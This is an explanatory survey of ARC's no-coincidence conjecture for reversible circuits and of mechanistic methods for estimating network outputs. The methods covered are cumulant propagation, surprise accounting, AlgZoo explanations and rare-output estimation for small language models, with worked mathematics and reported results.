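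Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center estimates how rare P is by treating C as a random permutation of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^-n. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is

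(1 - 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ exp(-2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and on average 1,024 of their outputs should too. The chance that none does is about 10^-445.

The conjecture concerns a verifier, an algorithm V that reads the circuit and an advice string and then accepts or rejects. V must run in polynomial time, so its running time may not exceed some fixed power of the circuit's size. The conjecture is that some V satisfies two conditions:

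- For every circuit with P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice is meant to point out whatever structure gives the circuit property P. It has to show that the circuit is special in a way that makes P plausible, but it does not have to prove that the circuit has P.

Whether a chance of 10^-445 rules out coincidence also depends on the number of circuits. ARC suggests circuits with n^2 layers, where each layer randomly divides the 3n bits among n gates and each gate is a random reversible function of three bits. The table compares the number of such circuits with the chance of P under the random-permutation model.

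| n | Circuits | Chance of P | Expected number with P by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^21,300 | 2^-1,480 | 2^19,800 |
| 16 | 2^92,700 | 2^-94,500 | 2^-1,800 |
| 20 | 2^186,000 | 2^-1,513,000 | 2^-1,327,000 |

At n = 10 there are so many circuits that a huge number could have P by coincidence. From n = 16 onwards, the estimate implies there should be none. The number of bits needed to describe a circuit grows only slightly faster than n^3, whereas 2^n grows exponentially, so the gap between them keeps widening.

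Circuits with P exist at every size. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns n final zeros into n final ones. The true share of circuits with P is therefore at least one divided by the number of circuits. At n = 16, this lower bound is already far above the estimate in the table. The random-permutation model is wrong about exactly those circuits that have P for a reason.

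Even at n = 10, structure is a much more likely cause of P than coincidence. A gate may carry an input bit through, meaning that one output bit always equals that input bit or its opposite. A random gate does this for a given input bit with probability 3/35. If gates carry one of the ten final zeros through all 100 layers and it comes out as a 1 among the last ten output bits, the output cannot end in ten zeros, so the circuit has P. The chance that a random circuit does this is about 3 × 10^-107, roughly 10^338 times the estimate for coincidences. ARC researchers who sampled small circuits with P also found that the structure responsible was obvious. But the conjecture requires advice for every circuit with P, so evidence about typical circuits cannot settle it.

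### Why ARC chose this property

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first candidate for an outrageous coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. A random function on n bits does this with probability 2^(-2^n), or about 10^-308 for n = 10. ARC gives two reasons for dropping this candidate.

Ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions. In some of the most natural families, such as very deep layered circuits, most circuits output the same bit on every input, much as very deep random ReLU networks give outputs of the same sign. A circuit from such a family that always outputs 1 is therefore unsurprising.

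A verifier would also need no explanation, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. If random circuits did behave like random functions, seven tests would be enough to reject more than 99% of them.

ARC then considered circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output n zeros. As with P, the chance that a random function has this property is about exp(-2^n), but a few tests can no longer tell such a circuit from a random function, which gives n zeros on only one input in 2^n. Random circuits of this kind can still give the same output for every input, but reversible circuits can't, because different inputs must give different outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson cite a 2025 proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent.

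The verifier will have to accept some circuits that lack P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits untouched and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Inputs that differ only in the first n bits then succeed or fail together, so the 2^(2n) inputs amount to only 2^n separate chances. The probability that none of them ends in n zeros is

(1 - 2^-n)^(2^n) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

For n = 10, learning that a random circuit leaves n bits untouched raises the probability of P from about 10^-445 to 0.37. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P, but these may have no further structure that distinguishes them from the rest. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects the verifier to accept all such circuits, including the 63% that lack P. The 99% condition allows this because very few random circuits leave n bits untouched.

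Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They consider random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, hidden layers of width n, and depth proportional to ln n. A network has their property if none of the 2^n inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or -1 gives an output whose coordinates are all negative.

As printed, this property is not rare. A given input makes all n output coordinates negative with probability 2^-n, so on average one of the 2^n inputs does so. If the outputs are nearly independent, the chance that no input does so is again about 1/e. The verifier would then have to accept about 37% of random networks while rejecting 99% of them, which is impossible. Checking only half of the output coordinates would fix this, because the average number of such inputs would be 2^(n/2) and the chance of having none would be about exp(-2^(n/2)). Dunbar and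 Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### How far the conjecture is from NP = coNP

An input that ends in n zeros and whose output does too proves that a circuit lacks P, and running the circuit once is enough to check such an input. The question "does this circuit have P?" is therefore in coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a short certificate of this kind can confirm every no answer.

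The Alignment Research Center also shows that deciding whether a reversible circuit has P is as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any circuit C that reads n bits, x, and outputs one bit, one can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three blocks unchanged if C outputs 1 on x, and flips every bit of z otherwise. If z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros exactly when C outputs 1 on x. The new circuit therefore has P exactly when C never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is a standard coNP-hard problem.

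If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks P, its advice strings would be short certificates for yes answers too, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. The conjecture is weaker because it allows mistakes on up to 1% of random circuits. Almost all random circuits look random in all the usual ways, so a verifier could begin by rejecting circuits that do.

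De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, examines how much this 1% matters. A circuit counts as a mistake if it lacks P but some advice still makes V accept it. That advice, together with an input that violates P, is a short certificate that the circuit is a mistake. Since deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any problem in NP, a fast method translates any circuit C into a circuit C' that lacks P exactly when C is a mistake.

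This gives a stricter verifier, which accepts C only if V accepts both C and C'. It still accepts every circuit with P, because such a circuit is not a mistake, so its C' also has P. But it rejects any mistake whose C' has no advice that V accepts.

The method needs an extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity. Roughly, some choice of translation must always catch at least a fixed share δ of the remaining mistakes. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 - δ. With δ = 10%, for example, 88 rounds would reduce the error rate from 1% to one in a million. The method can reduce the error rate to any positive level, but De Bona's upper limit on the verifier's running time grows exponentially as the rate shrinks.

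De Bona thinks the stronger version should make people less confident in the conjecture, and is inclined to believe it is false. Hilton replied that the amplified version, with its exponential running time, seems plausible, and that he does not see why Reduction-Regularity should hold. The running time matters because the number of circuits is finite. For n = 16 there are about 2^92,700 circuits, so an error rate below 2^-92,700 would mean no errors. If the verifier could reach such a rate in polynomial time, the conjecture would imply NP = coNP, but it does not imply this with the exponential running time in De Bona's version.

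As of October 2026, no proof or refutation of the conjecture appears to have been published. De Bona notes that a refutation would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP, which would be a historic result (here P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time). The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because those axioms may not rule out a circuit that has the property P by chance.

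ARC would also want to change the statement if someone found a verifier that succeeded through clever sampling. Hilton says that ARC would probably have to abandon the statement if P turned out not to be rare among random circuits. Proving or refuting this version might therefore do little to settle whether surprising behaviour in networks has an explanation.

### Do logic and statistics belong together?

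Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, at first rejected the idea behind the conjecture. ARC hoped for a single formal language that would include both logical proofs and statistical arguments, such as treating two events as independent. Vaintrob accepted that simple probability estimates often work in both number theory and statistical models, but he saw no reason to infer a common theory from this. Chemistry and information theory are both useful for studying DNA, for example, but that does not imply a theory that unites them.

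He partly changed his mind in 2025, after a conversation with Aaronson. If every surprising property of a circuit has a reason in its construction, the possible reasons must include both mathematical and statistical ones. One circuit might never output a certain string because a component searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and none exist. Explaining that circuit takes a mathematical proof. Another circuit might have an output bit that is always 1 because the bit depends on only three input bits. A random rule would give 1 on all eight settings of those bits with probability 1/256, so the explanation is statistical. A larger circuit could contain components of both kinds.

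Vaintrob still expects the most ambitious versions to fail. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so some reasons may be impossible to find. Cryptography can also hide a reason from anyone who lacks the key. He would prefer ARC to study particular systems with specific assumptions, and he did not think its results so far showed that the field was productive.

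*refuting NCP*, a personal research note, expects the principle to fail in general but accepts that it holds for many compressible systems, though for uninteresting reasons.

The strongest evidence for the principle comes from settings much simpler than a neural network. Before turning to circuits, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proved a version for random graphs, where the coincidence is an excess of triangles and the verifier has too little time to count them. They decided this setting was too simple to be informative. ARC had no complete example for harder cases in 2026. An ARC researcher writes that the organization does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires identifying and using structure, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

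### An explanation that exists may still be hard to find

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that suitable advice exists. The verifier can check advice in polynomial time, but finding it could take exponential time. Trying every 100-bit advice string would take as many attempts as testing a network on every 100-bit input, and useful advice is likely to be much longer.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shifted its focus to a goal that is easier to test, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network should be able to deduce the average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The basic version again assumes that someone supplies the explanation, and ARC acknowledges that an explanation nobody can find would be useless.

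It therefore proposes a second version, "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm watches the training process and builds up the explanation as the network learns. This algorithm may use about as much computing time as training itself, roughly doubling the total needed to produce a model. It could also record information that is not visible in the finished weights. If training tried many random networks and kept the one with the most extreme average, an observer of the process could report that selection, whereas someone who saw only the final network might look for a structural cause and not find one. Watching the process could also help when the finished weights are deliberately scrambled to hide how they work. It is unknown whether an explaining algorithm can keep up with the training of a large network. The most advanced case that ARC reported in 2025 was a network with one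 very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusted only the output weights, and that problem was still only partly solved.

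## How does a structural explanation change the estimated probability?

An explanation of a network helps with safety once it can be used to estimate a number, such as the network's failure rate. In the methods below, the weights are fixed and the input is random. Researchers randomize the weights only to check a method's average accuracy over many networks.

### Multiplying until someone points out a correlation

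Suppose a catastrophe detector returns 1 only when a model's output meets three conditions, and each condition holds on one input in a million. In this example from the Alignment Research Center, the structure of the model and its inputs also shows that the three conditions are independent. The failure rate is therefore

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

A tester who didn't know about this structure would need about 10^18 random inputs to see one failure. Measuring the three rates separately takes about three million inputs. With so few inputs, each condition occurs only about once, so the estimated product is at best a rough order of magnitude. A hundred times as many inputs would reduce the typical error in the product to about 17%.

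Often nobody knows whether such conditions are independent. The presumption of independence means multiplying their probabilities by default, then revising the estimate when someone points out a specific correlation. Wu and colleagues trace the search for a general estimation method of this kind to a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu.

For two events A and B, the change follows from an exact identity:

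Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B] + Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two conditions tend to occur together. If both have probability 10^-6 and their correlation is 0.001, the covariance is about 10^-9, a thousand times the product of the probabilities. When the first condition holds, the second also holds about one time in a thousand instead of one in a million. If the third condition is independent of the other two, the estimate rises from 10^-18 to about 10^-15. It would rise to 10^-6 if all three conditions always occurred together, and fall to zero if two of them could never occur together.

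A tester would need about a billion random inputs to see the first two conditions hold together once, so evidence of such a weak correlation would probably have to come from studying the model itself. Until someone rules out such correlations, 10^-18 is a best guess and not an upper limit.

### Passing a Gaussian through the layers

When a network's input is random, the value of every neuron is random too, and a network has far more than three of them. Covariance propagation keeps track of each neuron's mean and variance and of the covariance between every pair of neurons in a layer. Wu and colleagues give the procedure for an input made of independent standard Gaussians:

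1. Start with the input, whose coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance with one another.
2. Multiply by the weights. If a layer's values have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, and W is the next weight matrix, the weighted sums have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.
3. Treat the weighted sums as jointly Gaussian, and calculate the means and covariances after the activation function.
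4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. At the output, use the mean and variance to read off the probability of exceeding a threshold, as if the output were Gaussian.

Step 2 is exact for any distribution. The approximation is in step 3, which includes the correlations between pairs of neurons but no further dependence. This is still correct in the first hidden layer, because weighted sums of Gaussians are Gaussian.

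We can work out step 3 by hand for one ReLU neuron whose weighted sum Z is a standard Gaussian. The output's mean is the integral of z exp(-z^2/2)/√(2π) over positive z, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The square of Z has mean 1, and by symmetry half of that comes from positive values, so the squared output has mean 1/2. The output's variance is therefore 1/2 - 1/(2π), or about 0.341.

The same integrals work when Z has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write a = μ/σ, and let φ be the density of a standard Gaussian. Then

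mean output = μΦ(a) + σφ(a),

mean squared output = (μ^2 + σ^2)Φ(a) + μσφ(a).

The procedure estimates the covariance between two different neurons' outputs by multiplying the covariance of their weighted sums by the average slope of each neuron's activation function. For a ReLU neuron, the average slope is Φ(a), the probability that the neuron is active. If the weighted sums of two ReLU neurons are standard Gaussians with correlation r, each average slope is 1/2, so the estimated covariance of the outputs is r/4.

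Suppose that an output neuron adds up 100 independent ReLU outputs of this kind, each with weight 1/10. The sum has mean 3.99 and standard deviation 0.584. If failure means an output at least four standard deviations above the mean, or about 6.32, the Gaussian estimate of the failure rate is 3.2 × 10^-5. The true rate is about 1.2 × 10^-4, nearly four times the estimate.

### Correcting the Gaussian

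The estimate is too low because it uses only a mean and a variance, which don't capture the skew of ReLU outputs. These outputs are never negative but have no upper limit, and even a sum of 100 of them has a longer tail above its mean than below it.

Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. The third-order cumulant of three variables is the mean of the product of their deviations from their own means. The fourth-order cumulant of four variables is the mean of the product of their deviations, minus the value that mean would have if the variables were jointly Gaussian with the same covariances. For Gaussian variables, every cumulant beyond the second order is zero, so the higher cumulants act as corrections to a Gaussian.

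For independent variables, cumulants add. One ReLU output from the example has a third cumulant of about 0.326. Multiplying each output by 1/10 divides this by 1,000, and adding 100 of them gives 0.0326 for the output neuron. Divided by the cube of the standard deviation, that is a skewness of 0.164. A standard formula then adds

φ(t) × (skewness/6) × (t^2 - 1)

to the Gaussian estimate of the probability of landing t standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the result, and also the next correction, which uses the fourth cumulant and the square of the skewness.

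| Estimate of the tail probability | 4 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 9.9 × 10^-10 |
| With the first correction | 8.7 × 10^-5 | 6.8 × 10^-9 |
| With both corrections | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 2.1 × 10^-8 |
| True value, approximately | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 5.3 × 10^-8 |

Two corrections to the Gaussian estimate are almost enough at four standard deviations. At six, the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of about 50, and the corrected one by a factor of 2.5. Accurate estimates require more cumulants as events become rarer.

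Cumulant propagation carries these higher cumulants through the network along with the means and covariances. Multiplying by the weights is again exact. For the activation function, Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when their input is Gaussian. For ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, it begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z^2 - 1) - ...

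If two weighted sums are standard Gaussians with correlation r, each polynomial contributes one term to the covariance of the two outputs:

covariance = 0.25r + 0.0796r^2 + 0.0066r^4 + ...

With r = 0.5, the first term gives 0.125, the second raises the total to 0.145, and the third hardly changes it. The covariance rule of r/4 keeps only the first term. That term is usually enough in a wide random network, because the correlation between two different neurons is of order 1/√n for width n. At width 256, the correlation is around 1/16, so the second term adds about 2% to the first.

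A neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, however wide the network, so the first term alone would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances exactly, and they similarly treat higher cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. For odd orders, they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with random sampling.

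### Beating random sampling on wide random networks

In their May 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on random networks with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of width n. The networks have no biases, and their weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and must estimate its average output over standard Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any inputs. Its score is the squared error, averaged over many draws of the weights.

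The baseline is random sampling, which needs about 1/ε^2 inputs to reach a mean squared error of about ε^2. Each input takes about n^2 operations because every layer has n^2 weights, so the total is O(n^2/ε^2), where O means "up to a constant factor".

Cumulant propagation is more accurate when it tracks higher-order cumulants. With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error is O(1/n^K). But a layer of 256 neurons already has 256^3 third-order cumulants (about 17 million, counting every ordering), and each further order multiplies the count by 256. Wu and colleagues found a factorized form for the highest-order cumulants that takes up n times less space and can be kept through every step of the calculation. They prove that using this form gives a running time of O(n/ε^2), which is n times faster than sampling.

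The theorem requires the depth to stay fixed as the width grows, the activation functions to be polynomials, and the weights to be independent Gaussians. The target ε^2 must be at most order 1/n^2, but it must shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For larger targets, the proven running time only equals that of sampling. The constants hidden in the O can be large, and they grow with depth.

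The experiments used ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover because ReLU is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues varied the width from 4 to 256 and the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, with five draws of the weights for each setting. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs through the networks. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. In narrow networks, adding higher cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Two other activation functions gave similar results.

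These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method did less well when measured by running time, although it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to unoptimised code.

Depth is the more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. With third-order cumulants, doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth.

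### The contest on deeper networks

To find better methods, ARC set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, the program can use any method, including sampling, within a fixed number of operations.

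The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with width 256 and 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore made the networks wider and shallower in the second phase, with width 1,024 and 16 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). If the conjectured formula is right, this change should reduce the relative error of third-order cumulant propagation by a factor of 512. At the time of the announcement, the organisers were still re-evaluating the first-phase entries on unseen networks. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026.

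*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's summary of the first phase, based on entrants' own write-ups and produced with a language model's help in digesting them. It describes an improved version of cumulant propagation with 77% less squared error at 32 layers than the third-order method, though its error was still about eight times that of a sampling method with carefully spaced inputs. The team that developed this version also used a cumulant-based estimate of the ninth layer to correct a sampled estimate of the last one. This reduced the squared error by about 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

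### Estimating rare events

Replacing the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 above some value and 0 below it turns the average output into a failure rate. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 3 in networks of width 256, with three ReLU layers before the threshold. They applied third-order cumulants to 205 random networks and grouped the results by how rare the event was. The computing budget was about enough to sample 5,695 inputs.

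For events with a probability of around 2 × 10^-6, the typical error of cumulant propagation was below 30%. A sample of 5,695 random inputs would include no such event about 99% of the time, and the estimate would be zero. The remaining 1% of the time, it would include one, and the estimate would be about 100 times too high. Getting the error down to 30% by sampling would take more than six million inputs, or about 1,100 times the computing.

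Wu and colleagues also estimated the mean and variance of the value that enters the threshold from samples, and assumed that the value was Gaussian. This beat plain sampling on rare events. Estimating the third cumulant from samples as well worked better, and calculating the cumulants from the weights worked best. That advantage lasted down to probabilities of nearly 2 × 10^-8. For still rarer events, no method was much better than an estimate of zero.

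All these numbers are averages over a stated input distribution, so they do not bound the network's behaviour on the worst input. The isoperimetric inequality implies that, at a failure rate of 2 × 10^-6, at least half of all Gaussian inputs lie within about five standard deviations of a failure.

More computing does not solve this problem. By the 1/N criterion, ruling out every failure among 100-bit inputs would require an error below about 10^-30. If the theorem's running time of n/ε^2 also applied to such inputs, reaching that error at width 1,000 would take about 10^63 operations, whereas running a network with a few layers on all 2^100 inputs would take only about 10^37. Even then, the error would only be an average over random networks, with no certificate for the particular network being studied.

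Developers can still use an estimate of the average to make failures rarer. Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer could train a network to lower it, even if no test has ever produced a failure. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler task, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training on samples. One possible reason is that sampling errors are independent and partly cancel over many training steps, whereas the estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time. The networks also become less random as training proceeds, and the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

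### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle, the goal it adopted in 2025, applies to every kind of network and not only to random ones. In the Alignment Research Center's full statement, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation whose length is at most a constant times that of the weights. With this explanation, the estimator must meet three requirements for every ε:

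- It takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε^2 inputs.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε^2 times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve with 1/ε^2 inputs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the weights.

To prevent the explanation from just stating the network's average output, ARC splits the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to give the average output over the remainder for a randomly chosen context, and it is scored on its average error across contexts. If the context is 100 bits long, an explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for all 2^100 contexts, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

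The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The rule also forbids inferring that two neurons in a network are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 sampled inputs. A mechanistic estimator can examine randomly chosen cases but cannot generalise from them to the rest. By this standard, the estimate of 10^-18 is only partly mechanistic, because the three rates of one in a million come from samples.

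ARC illustrates the rule by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator that presumes independence starts from 50% for every number and corrects only the 1,000 it has checked, which gives 50.000002%. The mechanistic estimate is much better here because mathematicians have proved that the share approaches one half, although they have not proved the independence that the estimator presumes.

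The same rule can give absurd answers when an explanation is missing. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of 100 tested inputs of 100 bits, and the only available argument gives an average of 0. The mechanistic estimate is then 100/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-29. If the network outputs 1 on every input, sampling gives the right answer and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as possible. ARC replies, in line with the no-coincidence principle, that a short explanation must then exist and that the estimator should receive it.

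ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks leave little room for improvement. Suppose a network's average depends on 1,024 effectively random yes-or-no results, and there is time to calculate only 512 of them. A mechanistic estimator that counts the other 512 as half yes and half no has a typical error of 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling 512 times. With the three-condition detector, by contrast, knowing the structure reduced the number of inputs by a factor of about 300 billion. Trained networks contain a great deal of structure, so ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones.

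Nobody has a general proof of the matching sampling principle, and it is not yet fully precise because "mechanistic" has no definition. It is also a bold claim because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it implies that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

The evidence so far comes from particular random problems. The first that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) solved was to estimate how often a random vector x has a non-negative dot product with each of k given vectors, which are also drawn at random. Each condition holds half the time, so the presumption of independence gives 1/2^k. For three vectors at 60 degrees to one another, that is 1/8, while the true answer is 1/4, and the angles between pairs account for the whole difference. ARC's method handles many vectors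 by adding one condition at a time. After each step it replaces the combined condition with a polynomial approximation, and at the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. Random networks of fixed depth have also been solved, provided they are wide enough. Very deep or narrow random networks remain open, as do random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step.

### Counting the surprise that remains

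Sampling can give an accurate estimate without explaining the network's behaviour. ARC uses surprise accounting to measure how much an explanation achieves, counting surprise in bits. A result that had probability p adds log2(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about a fair coin toss adds one bit. The total is the surprise of everything we had to check for the explanation, plus the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced the network.

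Test results alone do poorly on this measure. If a network chooses between two answers and passes 1,000 random tests, each of which it had a one-half probability of passing beforehand, the results add 1,000 bits. A good explanation supports the same conclusion with far fewer surprising facts.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, small enough for researchers to attempt a full structural explanation. The most closely studied networks read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The weights are fixed, the numbers are independent standard Gaussians, and the quantity to explain is the network's accuracy.

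One network has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x_0 and x_1, so the second largest is the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. The network gives each position a score, and its answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Because the network uses ReLU without biases, this difference is linear on each of several wedge-shaped regions around the origin. In every region it equals a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1, where both coefficients are positive but vary from region to region.

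In four of the six regions, comparing the two coefficients shows that the answer is always right. The line x_0 = x_1, where the correct answer changes, runs through the other two. In those two, the network is wrong only in a thin sliver, because a_0 and a_1 agree to within about one part in 2^11. The slivers cover about one part in 2π × 2^11 of the plane by angle, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Random sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs to reach comparable precision.

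The explanation depends on these surprising facts:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in 2 regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation predicts the error rate so closely that almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two regions nearly equal. The researchers also used the explanation to write down weights that give the correct answer every time.

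Checking every region stops working in larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise would then exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper limit on the selection. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries in the weights. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

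The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers, uses 16 hidden neurons, and is 95.3% accurate. The researchers found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and that several others compute related maxima. They could describe 5 of the 16 neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. The researchers also used the idea of tracking maxima to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it uses 22 hidden neurons, most of which do not correspond to neurons in the trained network.

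This partial understanding did not give an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says it would be a major research breakthrough to estimate the accuracy from the weights and do as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It has published the network as an open challenge. A method has to succeed on average over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess about one network doesn't count.

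## How well are rare outputs of trained language models predicted?

Nobody has a full structural explanation of a trained language model, so researchers have tried cruder ways to estimate how often one produces a rare output. Wu and Hilton compared four methods on models small enough that they could measure the true rates. In their tests, the weights are fixed, the input is random, and the model always emits its top-ranked token, so the methods estimate a failure rate.

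### Models, inputs and scoring

The three models are transformers with one, two and four layers. They have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and were trained on web text and Python code. A model "fails" when it outputs one chosen target token as the next token.

The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long and come from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python tokens ending in a colon, English words in random order, and lists that begin like "A for American R for Return". The random tokens within each input are independent of one another.

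For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, or all such tokens in the two cases where there were fewer than 256. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2^16 times (65,536). With that many runs, plain sampling would miss an event of probability 10^-7 more than 99% of the time.

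If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the score is the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q - ln(p/q) - 1.

The loss is zero when q = p and depends only on the ratio of the two, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten gives the same loss at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. It penalises underestimates more heavily, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

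Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which would have an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens, whose true probabilities they knew.

### Extrapolating from typical inputs

Two of the methods run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate to rare ones. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

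The simpler method fits a Gaussian. On each input, it records the target token's logit minus the highest logit. This difference is usually well below zero, and the token comes top when the difference reaches zero. The method measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the difference, and reads off the chance of reaching zero as if the difference were Gaussian. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a formula with a similar shape,

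exp(-(aμ/(σ + ε))^2 + b) + c,

and chose its four constants to fit the true probabilities.

Even with this help, the method barely beat giving every token the same estimate. On the four-layer model, its average loss was 2.48, compared with 2.62 for the best constant estimate. Wu and Hilton do not diagnose the failure, but if every token's tail had departed from the Gaussian in the same way, the fitted constants could have absorbed much of the error. So μ/σ must be a poor guide to which of these tokens are rarer. The mean and standard deviation mostly reflect ordinary inputs, and two tokens can have similar values of both but very different tails. If the spread relevant to the tail is just 10% larger than the measured σ, an event at six standard deviations becomes about 25 times more likely.

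The second method, quadratic logit decomposition, works with the model's last internal activations, the 512 numbers that the final weight matrix turns into logits:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 numbers for each.
2. Shift and rescale these vectors so that their coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. This step is called whitening.
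3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the target token come top. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest way to produce the token.
4. Split each recorded vector into the part along that direction and the remainder.
5. Treat the two parts as independent, pair every first part with every remainder, and calculate the share of the n^2 pairs that make the target token come top.

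The 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, but the program does not have to check each one. For a given remainder, the first parts that produce the token form a single interval, so the program can sort the first parts once and then look up how many fall inside each remainder's interval.

Step 5 applies the presumption of independence to a trained model. The number of runs this saves depends on how much each of the two parts contributes to the event. For an event of probability 10^-8, plain sampling needs about 100 million runs. The pairing needs only about 10,000 if both parts contribute equally, but it saves no runs if only one part matters.

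Whitening removes correlation but not other kinds of dependence. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples than its budget allowed, its accuracy levelled off below that of the sampling methods described next. They conclude that the independence assumption was the main limit, because more samples would have made up for an uneven split.

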